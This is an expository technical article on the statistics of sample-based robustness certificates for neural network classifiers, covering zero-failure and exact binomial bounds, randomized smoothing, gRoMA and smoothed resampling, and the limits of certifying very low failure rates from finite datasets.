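# Sampling from a Finite Dataset and the Validity of Probabilistic Robustness Certificates

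## What a sample-based robustness certificate claims and what it assumes

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. A neural network classifier can be very accurate and still change its output when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. A classifier is robust if its output stays the same under such small alterations. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee of robustness, either around one particular input or across inputs in general. For large networks, a complete proof usually takes too much computation, so many certificates are probabilistic. They use random samples, tolerate a small share of failures, and have a small chance of being false. A certificate about inputs in general also depends on an assumption about where those inputs come from, which developers can seldom satisfy fully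 because they have only a finite dataset.

### From one input to a distribution of inputs

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) defines a model F as locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within a fixed distance ρ (the perturbation radius) of x. For images, distance is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ distance) or as the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values (the L2 distance).

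A local robustness check is a procedure that decides, for one input, whether the model meets this definition at radius ρ. Checking every neighbour individually is infeasible, because even a small greyscale image of a digit has more than 10²⁰⁰ of them, according to *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025). *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) calls the check an oracle and allows it to be either a formal verifier or an adversarial attack. Formal verifiers can prove that no input within the radius changes the class, but they need a lot of computation. Adversarial attacks search for an input that does change the class and report the closest one they find. They are fast, but failing to find such an input doesn't prove that none exists. If the check is an attack, any later statistic therefore counts only the failures that attack can find.

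Blohm and colleagues point out that requiring local robustness at every possible input would force a classifier to give the same answer everywhere, since any border between two classes has points just on either side of it. A more useful aim is to bound the probability of meeting an input that fails the robustness check, which is defined only for a given distribution of inputs.

The data distribution, D, is the unknown probability distribution from which the inputs of interest are assumed to come. In Mu and Lim's example, D is a distribution over handwritten digits, and the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, are a sample from it. A developer has only a dataset of n points. These points are kept apart from the training data because training fits the model to the training points, so its behaviour on them is a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones.

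The empirical distribution gives each of the n points in the dataset probability 1/n. Unlike D, it is completely known, and a computer can draw from it any number of times by picking points at random with replacement. Resampling means making new inputs this way, with or without added noise.

The failure rate p is the probability that an input drawn from D fails the local check. A population certificate is a guarantee that p is below some small number ε. Because the guarantee is based on random draws, an unlucky sample can produce a false one. A certification procedure is valid if it issues false certificates with probability at most a second number, δ. Proofs of validity generally assume that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every draw comes from the same distribution and none depends on another. For a population certificate, that distribution has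 to be D.

### Draws of noise and draws of inputs

Some robustness guarantees easily satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. The best-known example is randomized smoothing, for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee. The method builds a smoothed classifier g from an ordinary classifier f. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class that f is most likely to output under this noise. If that class has probability p_A above one half, then g gives the same answer at every point within L2 distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The more consistently f classifies the noisy copies, the larger this radius is.

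Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues run f on 100,000 noisy copies of the image, count how often the leading class appears, and turn the count into a lower bound on p_A. With their settings, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns a radius in which g is not robust. The resulting per-input certificate is a guarantee about one fixed input, under perturbations from a distribution that the developer chose. The noise comes from a random number generator whose settings are in the code, so the draws are i.i.d. by construction. If the bound is too loose, the developer can draw another 100,000 copies, which takes more computing time. The certificate does not depend on the data distribution D, so it is equally valid for an image of television static.

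The distribution D becomes relevant when results are averaged over inputs. The usual headline number is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of a test set that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a subsample of 500 test images. For those 500 images, the figure relies only on the noise draws. Extending it to photographs of that kind in general also requires the 500 images to be i.i.d. draws from D, and even then a 95% binomial interval runs from roughly 45% to 53%. Narrowing that interval requires more images, since raising the noise draws from 100,000 to a million per image would have almost no effect on it.

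In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) describe an assessor who samples m data points from the conditions in which the system will operate and perturbs each one n times. The network therefore has to run mn times, which comes to 50 million runs for the ImageNet experiment. They found that cutting the number of perturbations per data point by one or two orders of magnitude commonly shrinks the certified radius by only about 20%. An engineer can therefore choose the number of perturbations to fit the compute budget, but the number of data points depends on how much data was collected.

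The same difference appears when researchers change the claim and keep the method. Randomized smoothing is slow because it needs about 2,000 model runs for every input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of that work with a test that needs a single run to decide whether to approve an input. In exchange, they give up the guarantee for each input and offer a marginal guarantee that, over many future inputs, the average rate at which the test approves an input whose predicted class an adversary has flipped is at most α. They calibrate the test on 200 to 500 held-out points, which must be exchangeable with the clean future inputs, meaning that their joint distribution would be the same in any order. Per-input smoothing does not require this assumption. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than i.i.d., but it still ties the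 guarantee to the source of the data, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say that a shift in that source threatens it.

Occasionally the distribution of the inputs is known. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) studies networks whose random input has a known or well-modelled distribution. It uses N independent samples of the input to certify that the output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. A developer who needs more samples can generate them from that distribution, so getting enough samples for a guarantee over the whole input distribution is no harder than for a smoothing certificate. Developers can't do this for photographs or handwriting, because the distributions of those inputs are not known.

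### The zero-failure bound

The number of draws a population certificate requires is easiest to derive when every input passes.

Fix the model, the local check and the radius before looking at any data. Draw s inputs independently from D and run the check on each. Issue the certificate "p is below ε" only if all s inputs pass. This procedure can go wrong in just one way: the failure rate is really ε or more, and the sample happens to contain no failure. If p is at least ε, a single draw passes with probability at most 1 − ε. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all s of them pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^s. The procedure is therefore valid whenever

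(1 − ε)^s ≤ δ.

Solving for ε gives the smallest bound that s clean draws can support:

ε = 1 − δ^(1/s) ≈ ln(1/δ)/s.

The approximation is very accurate when s is large. For δ = 0.05 it is about 3/s, known in statistics as the rule of three. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula in smoothing, but they sample noise instead of inputs. If the classifier assigns all n noisy copies of an image to the same class, then with confidence 1 − α the probability of that class is at least α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ even for a classifier whose prediction never changes. Their plots of certified accuracy drop to zero at this limit. The limit is a minor problem for smoothing because more noise samples can always be drawn to raise it.

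Reducing ε requires many more draws than reducing δ by the same factor. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of draws, because δ sits inside a logarithm. Cutting ε by a factor of one hundred multiplies the number of draws by one hundred, so a developer who wants to rule out rare failures needs a large sample mainly because ε must be small.

The confidence level 1 − δ describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular certified model is robust. If many developers ran the procedure on models that fail at a rate of ε or more, at most a fraction δ of them would draw a sample with no failures and issue a false certificate.

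The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels or classes. Blohm and colleagues stress the same independence for their own, more elaborate certificate. It is the main attraction of the sampling approach, because it makes certifying networks with millions of parameters feasible. However, the whole guarantee depends on the sample being drawn from D, and no knowledge of the model can make up for a sample that was not.

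### Ten thousand images and a one-in-ten-thousand failure rate

A developer has 10,000 images that were not used in training, as many as in the test set of MNIST or of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The developer wants a certificate with ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.01, the values Blohm and colleagues chose for their larger experiments. These values mean that fewer than one input in 10,000 fails the check, and that the procedure is wrong at most one time in a hundred.

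The zero-failure bound requires about 46,050 independent draws from D, all of which must pass. The certificate of Blohm and colleagues, which covers all radii and confidence thresholds at once, requires 989,534. If all 10,000 images pass and are i.i.d. draws from D, they support ε ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. A single failure would weaken the bound further. For a system that handles a million inputs a day, the supported ε allows up to 460 expected failures a day, compared with up to 100 for the target ε.

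Ten thousand clean results are weak evidence for a failure rate as low as one in 10,000. A model that fails on exactly one input in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 independent draws without a failure. A developer who certified ε = 10⁻⁴ on that evidence could be issuing false certificates at 37 times the permitted rate.

Having too few points makes the bound weaker than the developer wanted, but the bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ is still valid. A bound computed with s set to 46,050 may not be valid if someone makes up the difference with draws that did not come from D.

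Dependence is a more serious problem, because the step that multiplies the probabilities is valid only for independent samples. Suppose the 10,000 images are video frames, ten from each of 1,000 scenes, and that frames from one scene always pass or fail together. The developer has then observed only 1,000 independent outcomes, and the valid bound is about 4.6 × 10⁻³, ten times weaker than it would be for 10,000 independent images. The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would carry as much information as the dependent ones, in this case 1,000. Real dependence is rarely this simple, and it may not be detectable from the images alone.

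The points can also come from the wrong distribution, in which case the calculation bounds the failure rate for a different population. Mu and Lim remark in a footnote that MNIST could be considered an unbiased sample if the population is taken to be the handwriting of American employees and high-school students. A certificate computed from it does not obviously apply to forms filled in across Europe, where many people write 1 and 7 differently. Whether it applies depends on coverage, the probability that an input met in use is of a kind present in the dataset. If one input in a hundred is of a kind that the dataset lacks, and the model fails on all inputs of that kind, the failure rate in use is at least 1%. All 10,000 images can still pass, and the formula then gives a bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴.

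Developers and researchers have responded to the gap in four ways. The simplest is to check each of the 10,000 images once and accept the ε that 10,000 samples support. The second, used by Blohm and colleagues, is to add random noise to the images to produce as many noisy copies as the theorem requires. The third is to fit a generative model to the data and draw the required number of new inputs from it. The fourth is to certify a failure rate for every distribution within a stated distance of the one that supplied the data. The developer then has to argue that the distribution of inputs in use lies within that distance.

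## Counting each data point once

The developer checks each of the 10,000 images once and claims only the failure rate that the 10,000 results support, even if it is disappointing. There is a strong case for stopping there, because the method needs only the i.i.d. assumption. It requires no model of how the images arose and no assumption about the shape of D.

No other analysis of the same outcomes can certify a smaller ε at the same confidence level. Any procedure that certifies an ε below 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ whenever all 10,000 points pass would issue false certificates more than 1% of the time if the true failure rate were exactly ε. A developer who wants a smaller ε from the same sample has to add an assumption about D or about the network, and the certificate's validity then depends on that assumption.

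### Exact and Hoeffding bounds

The zero-failure formula applies only to samples in which every point passes. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published a bound in 1934 that works for any number of failures. If k of n points fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value p_U at which a sample with k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_U^i · (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = δ.

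If the failure rate were above p_U, the probability of k or fewer failures would be below δ, so the developer rules out such rates. The bound falls below the true p only for the lowest counts, which together have probability at most δ. When k = 0, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes (1 − p_U)^n = δ, which gives the zero-failure bound.

Statisticians call this bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution. The usual textbook approximation replaces that distribution with a normal curve, and it gives an upper bound of zero for any sample with no errors, however small. Mu and Lim also recommend exact tests over approximations, but their worked example contains a mistake. With 2 errors in 30 trials, an approximate interval starts at 1.5%, and they treat this as evidence that the error rate is at most 1%. An interval entirely above 1% is evidence that the rate exceeds 1%,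 so the approximation and the exact test agree in this case.

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 is more general. It covers the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, including graded scores as well as passes and failures. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average failure rate is no more than

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

above the average in the sample. For 10,000 points and δ = 0.01, the two bounds on the failure rate are as follows.

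| Failures in 10,000 points | Exact bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046% | 1.52% |
| 1 | 0.066% | 1.53% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 1.62% |

Hoeffding's inequality adds the same 1.52 percentage points in every row because the added term depends only on n and δ. The term allows for the greatest possible variation in outcomes, which occurs when half the points fail. Rare failures vary far less, and the exact bound is tighter because it accounts for this. Certifying ε = 10⁻⁴ takes 46,050 clean points with the exact bound and about 230 million with Hoeffding's inequality. There is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for plain passes and failures, but it is convenient when the local check returns a score. Both bounds assume that the points are independent and were not used to choose the model.

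### From per-input certificates to a population certificate

The local check can itself be a per-input certificate. The developer tries to certify each data point, counts the successes, and uses that count to bound the share of the population for which certification would succeed.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies robustness for language models that choose an answer from a fixed list. The perturbations are random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, such as different formatting or typing errors. For each example, Zhou and colleagues measure the margin, which is the distance from the model's internal representation of the prompt to the boundary where its answer would change. They certify the example if the margin is larger than the average loss that perturbations cause plus an allowance for variation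 around that average. The model should then answer correctly on at least a share 1 − φ of the perturbed versions.

A remark in their appendix extends this to the population. Suppose that m examples are i.i.d. draws and that s of them receive a certificate. With probability at least 1 − ψ over the draw of the examples, the model answers a new, randomly perturbed example correctly with probability at least

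(1 − φ) · (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / (2m))),

or zero if the second bracket is negative. If 450 of 500 examples receive a certificate and ψ = 0.05, then s/m is 0.9 and the square root is 0.061. With 95% confidence, at least 83.9% of the population could be certified. Zhou and colleagues set φ to 0.1, which brings the guaranteed rate of correct answers down to 75.5%. The exact binomial bound would give 87.5% and 78.8% from the same 450 successes.

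Here ψ is the probability that the sample of examples misleads the developer. φ is a failure rate among perturbations, so it multiplies the result and does not affect the confidence. When the per-input certificates also come from random samples, as in randomized smoothing, their error probability must be added to ψ. If each certificate has a 0.001 chance of being false, the chance that at least one of 500 is false can be as high as 0.5. Adding ψ gives a total error probability of up to 0.55, which is useless. Reducing the chance to 0.00002 per input lowers this maximum to 0.06.

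Another argument tolerates a few false certificates. An input that is not robust receives a certificate with probability at most 0.001, so the share of robust inputs in the population is at least the share that would receive certificates minus 0.001. The developer subtracts 0.001 from 0.839 to get 0.838 and keeps the original 95% confidence.

Neither correction is available for the certificates of Zhou and colleagues, because nobody has quantified the chance that they are false. The certificates depend on how far perturbations can move the margin, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that range from half of the perturbed copies. A rare perturbation outside the estimated range could make a certificate false, and ψ does not account for this. On the other half of the copies, accuracy on the certified examples was close to 100%.

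Zhou and colleagues' results also show how much a small sample weakens the guarantee. In their best case, Qwen-3-8B chose titles for five-sentence stories after a correction for the average effect of the perturbations. They certified 94.3% of the examples, and the model made no errors on perturbed held-out examples, but the population guarantee was only 70.2%. The certified share corresponds to 66 of 70 examples, and for a sample of that size Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 16 percentage points. The exact bound would have raised the guarantee to about 78.7%.

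### Averaging local scores with gRoMA

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) describes a tool that gives each input a graded score. The user supplies a finite set of labelled inputs, I, meant to represent the input space, and picks a category such as airplanes. The tool draws n inputs of that category at random from I and skips any that the network misclassifies. It computes a local robustness score for each remaining input, averages the scores, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an error term.

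The local scores come from RoMA, a method that Levy and Katz (2021) designed for accidental perturbations, such as those from a scratched lens. RoMA estimates the probability that a random perturbation within a given radius will not make the network confidently wrong. It runs the network on randomly perturbed copies of the input and, for each one, records the highest confidence given to any incorrect class. If these values follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often a new value would exceed a chosen threshold. In one example with 10,000 copies, the mean was 0.499, the standard deviation 0.059 and the threshold 0.6, which gave a local score of about 96%.

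Levy and Katz use the normal curve because they consider it infeasible to count failures directly when failures are extremely rare. The curve lets them estimate small probabilities from a few hundred copies. However, only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images initially gave values that passed the Anderson–Darling test, a standard test of normality. For the others, RoMA applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the values to a power chosen to make their distribution look normal. If the transformed values also fail the test, RoMA returns no score.

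Passing the test means only that the sampled values do not visibly depart from a normal curve, although Levy and Katz regard it as a guarantee that the scores are sound. An estimate for failures too rare to appear in the sample is still an extrapolation into the tail. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact counting method on networks small enough for the exact method to finish within 24 hours. The results differed by at most 1%. That is good accuracy for a score of 95%, but it is little evidence that RoMA can accurately estimate failure rates far below 1%.

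The error term in gRoMA has a similar weakness. Levy and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on 100 images per category and found average scores between 99.52%, for cats and ships, and 99.91%, for airplanes. They reported that the chance of an error above 5 percentage points was below 0.16% for ships and below 0.0005% for airplanes. For 100 scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality only limits that chance to 61%, even for errors in one direction. Levy and colleagues obtained the smaller figures by replacing the range from 0 to 1 with a range of five standard deviations on either side of the observed average, which they again justified by assuming normality.

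This replacement excludes the case that a certificate most needs to cover, in which the network does much worse on a minority of images. Suppose that slightly more than 5% of airplane images had a local score of zero. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 0.5% of the time, and the estimated average would then be wrong by more than the tolerance. That probability is roughly a thousand times the reported risk. The tolerance is also much wider than the 0.4-point gap between the best and worst categories, so the error bound does not support ranking the categories.

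### One joint draw of input and perturbation

Mu and Lim's tower robustness is also an average over inputs and perturbations, but estimating it doesn't require a normal curve. It is the probability that a model correctly labels a random perturbation, within radius ρ, of an input drawn from D. The name comes from the tower law of probability, which says that averaging over the perturbations of each input and then over the inputs gives the same number as averaging over both at once.

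An input together with its perturbation therefore counts as a single draw from a slightly blurred version of D. A developer can perturb each of the 10,000 images once, count the errors and apply the exact bound. Ten errors would limit the error rate to 0.20% at δ = 0.01. Perturbing each image m times is allowed, but it helps only up to a point. If B is the variance of the error rate between images and W is the average variance between perturbations of one image, the average over n images has variance

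B/n + W/(nm).

More perturbations reduce the second term. Only more images reduce the first.

Tower robustness differs from the failure rate p. A model that withstands 99.9% of the random perturbations of every image has a tower robustness of 99.9%, but it may still have an adversarial example close to every image, which would make p equal to 1.

Mu and Lim do not use the single-perturbation method in their experiments. They run an exact binomial test on each test image to decide whether the share of misclassified neighbours is at most κ, with significance level α. If a share q of the images passes, their lower bound on tower robustness is

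(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α).

With κ and α both at their default of 0.1, even a model that passes on every image gets a bound of only 73.6%. Setting both to 0.01 raises this maximum to 97% but requires more perturbations per image. The highest reported bound for CIFAR-10 is just over 90.6%, for a network trained specifically for probabilistic robustness.

The share q comes from the 10,000 test images, and the formula does not account for those images being a sample. Hoeffding's inequality would subtract at most 1.5 points at 99% confidence, so the bound would remain above 89%. The correction is small, but without it the result applies only to the 10,000 images.

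### The dataset as a finite population

A claim about a dataset and a claim about D require different evidence, even when the numbers are similar. If a developer runs a deterministic check on all 10,000 images in a dataset and 10 fail, the dataset's failure rate is exactly 0.1%. This result requires no δ or i.i.d. assumption, and it holds even if the images are clustered. If the dataset is a hospital's archive of 10,000 scans and the hospital wants to classify only those scans, this is the only failure rate it needs.

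Sampling from the dataset is also valid when the claim is about the dataset. A random number generator picks the images, so the sample is random regardless of where the images came from. Suppose the developer checks 5,000 of the 10,000 images, chosen at random without replacement, and all of them pass. With 99% confidence, fewer than 7 images in the whole dataset fail, or less than 0.07%. If the images are i.i.d. draws from D, the same 5,000 passes limit the failure rate under D to 0.092% at the same confidence. If all 10,000 images pass, the failure rate in the dataset is zero, but the bound for D is still 0.046%, and lowering it requires new images.

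Levy and colleagues define the quantity that gRoMA estimates as a probability over the finite set I. Random draws from I justify a claim about I, but extending that claim to all airplanes requires I to be a fair sample of airplanes. They acknowledge this by asking for a domain expert who can supply representative inputs. In their experiment, all the airplane images showed the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the network's training data. The 99.91% score therefore applies to that aircraft and may not hold for biplanes or fighter jets.

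### A proposal for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using RoMA and gRoMA to certify AI systems before release. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be robust without stating an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure one. Under their proposal, a public authority sets a threshold, the highest acceptable failure probability, and specifies the kinds of perturbation to consider. The developer then runs the statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed the threshold. Setting the threshold publicly before the test is an advantage because an outside assessor can repeat the test and contradict the developer.

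Levy and Perl's case study is an automatic emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They take the threshold from aviation, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, and divide it among glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. The developer then samples n correctly classified images "from the operational domain" and runs gRoMA on them. Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept. They give no value for n and no measured failure rate, and leave a test on a real system to future work.

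The paper notes that the reliability of statistical verification depends on the sampling method, but it does not explain how a developer should collect the images, which roads and weather to include, or how to make the images independent. The sampling problem it discusses under limitations is that random perturbations may miss a narrow region in which the network fails. It also warns that a material change in the operating environment invalidates the certificate. It does not discuss the problem caused by restricting the sample to correctly classified images. This restriction leaves out any pedestrian whom the network misses even in the unperturbed image, although this may be the most dangerous failure.

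The method cannot verify the threshold in practice. Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the n needed for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but do not give the result. For scores between 0 and 1, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing them at a million images per second would take about 73,000 years. Estimating a narrower range from the data would reduce n but bring back the weakness in gRoMA's error term. The threshold is also a rate per hour, while gRoMA returns a probability per perturbed image, so the developer would need to know how many images the system processes in an hour.

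### Very low failure rates

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before anyone tried to certify neural networks. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* both concluded that testing safety-critical software cannot demonstrate failure rates around 10⁻⁹ per hour in any practical amount of time. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that rate at 99% confidence would require 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than 50 years.

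According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for t hours without failing, and an observer has no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about one half. A test therefore supports predictions over periods about as long as the test. Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy, with several separately written programs voting on each output, could not help. Its benefit depends on the programs failing independently, and demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would take just as much testing.

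A serious objection to counting each data point once is that the method cannot certify the failure rates regulators require of flight controls, even with more computing power. Levy and Katz used the normal distribution for a related reason.

The limit comes from the evidence, so a method that reports a much lower failure rate than counting does from the same 10,000 passes has relied on an assumption. Aviation does not rely on testing alone for its figure of 10⁻⁹ either. Levy and Perl themselves say that certifiers of flight software also examine the source code, trace every requirement through development and use formal proofs. They say these methods do not work for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many learned weights that nobody can inspect in the same way. Applying aviation's threshold to neural networks without this other evidence means relying on the statistical test alone.

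A developer can still supply other evidence, such as a formal proof for part of the input space or a separate monitor that stops the vehicle when conditions leave the tested range. Counting alone is enough when the limit on the failure rate is less strict. With δ = 0.01 and no failures, 459 points support a bound of 1% and 4,603 support a bound of 0.1%.

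## Drawing noisy copies of the data points

With added noise, a dataset of 10,000 images no longer limits the number of draws. The extra draws require only computing time, and the developer treats them as if they had come from D. The argument is that a photograph of a dog with a little grain added is still a plausible photograph of a dog, so noisy copies may imitate fresh inputs well enough. If they don't, real images in a separate test set should violate the guarantee more often than it allows. Blohm and colleagues use this method and checked the results of 230 verification runs against test images.

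### Plain and smoothed resampling

Plain resampling adds no noise to the points it picks. Statisticians use it in the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the dataset, each usually as large as the original, and recomputes a statistic such as an average on each one. The spread of the results estimates how much the statistic would vary from one dataset to another. Drawing more samples lets us calculate that spread more precisely, but only a larger dataset reduces the spread itself.

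Plain resampling is of little use for a robustness certificate because a deterministic local check always gives the same result for the same image. Drawing 989,534 times from 10,000 images repeats each image about 99 times, and all the draws pass if the 10,000 images pass. Hörmann and Leydold (2000), in *Automatic Random Variate Generation for Simulation Input*, describe the same drawback in computer simulations that use recorded measurements, where resampling can only return the few values already in the sample, even when the real quantity varies continuously.

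Their remedy is to add noise, which turns plain resampling into the smoothed bootstrap. To make one new value, the computer picks a data point X_I at random, draws a noise value W with mean zero, and returns

Y = X_I + bW.

The bandwidth b sets the size of the noise. If the noise has density k, then Y has the density

f̂(x) = (1/(nb)) · Σ (from i = 1 to n) k((x − X_i)/b).

This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating an unknown distribution by placing a small bump of probability on every data point and averaging the bumps. Hörmann and Leydold stress that sampling from f̂ does not require computing it. *Confidence Bands for the Gradient Lines of a Density Function* (2026) calls this sampling method well known but restricts it to kernels that are never negative, since a bump with negative parts is not a probability distribution. Gaussian noise meets this condition.

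*Smooth bootstrapping of copula functionals* (2021) notes that, given the dataset, the smoothed bootstrap is equivalent to sampling from the kernel density estimate f̂. With the 10,000 images fixed, the noisy copies are therefore i.i.d. draws from f̂. This matters for certificates because a theorem about i.i.d. samples then holds for f̂, and for D only as far as f̂ resembles D.

Statisticians have good reasons to add noise in other settings. *Double bootstrapping for visualising the distribution of descriptive statistics of functional data* (2021) adds it to avoid repeated curves in samples of curves. *Bootstrapping Persistent Betti Numbers and Other Stabilizing Statistics* (2020) studies statistics that describe the shape of a cloud of points, such as the number of holes in it. For these statistics, the smoothed bootstrap can converge to the right answer as n grows even where the plain bootstrap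 fails. The proof requires D to have a density, so no single value has positive probability. Both papers use resampling to estimate how a statistic varies, not to make up for uncollected data.

Choosing a bandwidth for smoothing is much harder for images than for a single measured quantity. For a single quantity with Gaussian noise, Hörmann and Leydold set the bandwidth to about 1.06 n^(−1/5) times the standard deviation of the data. With 10,000 points, the noise has a standard deviation about 17% as large as that of the data and raises the variance by roughly 3%. They also give a correction that shrinks the values back to the original variance. For data with several components, they warn that acceptable estimates need very large samples. In d dimensions the exponent in such rules becomes −1/(d + 4), which is −1/788 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. Ten thousand to that power is 0.99, so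 the rule would give noise almost as large as the variation in the dataset, which would obscure the digit.

Blohm and colleagues add far less noise. It is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8/256, about 3% of the range from black to white, so every copy stays close to its original.

### Robustness and confidence as a pair

The certificate that needs 989,534 draws covers more than one perturbation radius. It also accounts for the classifier's prediction confidence, which is the score between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to the class it predicts. Confident predictions should be harder to overturn, and a user might act only on those.

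Blohm and colleagues replace every input with two numbers, its robustness and the network's confidence in its prediction. Robustness is the distance from the input to the nearest input of a different class that the local check finds. They call the plane of these pairs the quality space. An image of 784 or 3,072 pixel values becomes a single point in this plane, so the required sample size does not grow with the size of the image or the network.

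For a radius ρ and a confidence threshold κ, the counterexamples are the inputs with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ. They lie in a corner region of the plane, R(ρ, κ). A developer who fixes ρ and κ before looking at the data can apply the zero-failure bound to this region. The bound is not valid for a region chosen after the results show that it is empty, because a large enough choice of regions will nearly always include an empty one.

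An ε-net solves this problem. It is a set of points that has at least one point in every region of a given family whose probability is at least ε. If the sampled pairs form an ε-net for the corner regions, then every corner region that contains no sampled pair has probability below ε, even if the region is chosen after the sampling.

The number of draws needed to obtain an ε-net depends on how flexible the family of regions is. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that can be placed so that, for every subset of them, some region contains that subset and none of the other points. For corner regions it is 2. For example, if one point has robustness 0.1 and confidence 0.6, and another has robustness 0.2 and confidence 0.9, then some corner region contains both, some region contains neither,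 and each point is alone in some region. This is impossible with three points, because a region that contains the point with the highest robustness and the point with the lowest confidence must also contain any remaining point.

The proof imagines a second sample of the same size s. Suppose that a region of probability at least ε contains no point of the first sample. The second sample will usually have at least εs/2 points in it. Now pool both samples and split them at random into two halves. The chance that all of those εs/2 or more points land in the second half is at most 2^(−εs/2). Corner regions can divide the 2s pooled points in at most (2s)² different ways, so the probability that any region causes trouble is at most (2s)² times that chance, with a small correction for the word "usually". Requiring the total to be at most δ gives

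s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−εs/8))).

Because s appears on both sides, the smallest solution has to be found numerically. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and an error probability of 0.005, it is 989,534 draws. The zero-failure bound needed about 46,050 draws for the same ε, so the freedom to choose ρ and κ afterwards multiplies the number of draws needed by about 21.

### Restricting the claim to confident predictions

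A small probability of R(ρ, κ) can be a very weak result. If only one input in 20,000 reaches confidence κ, the region has a probability below 10⁻⁴ even if the network fails on all of those inputs. The useful quantity is the conditional failure rate, the share of failures among inputs with confidence of at least κ. It equals the probability of R(ρ, κ) divided by the probability of reaching κ.

Blohm and colleagues therefore require κ to be low enough that at least a share p_min of inputs reaches it. They verify this with the same sample. For p_min = 0.01 and 989,534 draws, their condition requires about 13,100 draws, or 1.3%, to reach κ. The small excess over 1% allows for chance. They allot half of δ to this step and half to the ε-net. With probability at least 1 − δ, if no sampled pair lies in R(ρ, κ), then

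Pr(robustness < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) < ε/p_min.

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01, the certificate limits failures among confident predictions to 1%, even though the sample was large enough for an ε of 0.01%.

The result is easiest to use as a curve M(κ), which gives the lowest robustness found among sampled inputs with confidence at least κ. The curve rises in steps and stops at the highest threshold that meets the p_min condition. A user can read off a radius for a new prediction from its confidence. The probability that a new input lies below the curve is less than ε times the number of steps.

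All of this assumes i.i.d. draws from D. If a developer uses 10,000 real images once each, the same formula gives an ε of about 0.0072. At p_min = 0.01, the bound on the conditional failure rate is then 0.72 instead of 0.01, which is too weak to be useful. Much of the difference arises because the bound covers all radii and thresholds together. If a single radius and threshold are fixed in advance, and 100 of the 10,000 images reach the threshold and all 100 pass, the exact bound limits the conditional failure rate to 4.5% at 99% confidence.

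### The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Blohm and colleagues trained four kinds of network, two for each dataset. The smallest had 39,000 weights and the largest, VGG11, almost ten million. They divided the training data into five parts and trained five copies of each network, leaving out a different part each time. They did this once with standard training and once with TRADES, which trains on adversarially altered images, for a total of 40 networks.

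The images for the certificate came from the 20% of the training data left out of training, which is 12,000 images for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. For each draw, the program picked one of these images at random and added the Gaussian noise. Neither training nor certification used the official test set of 10,000 images.

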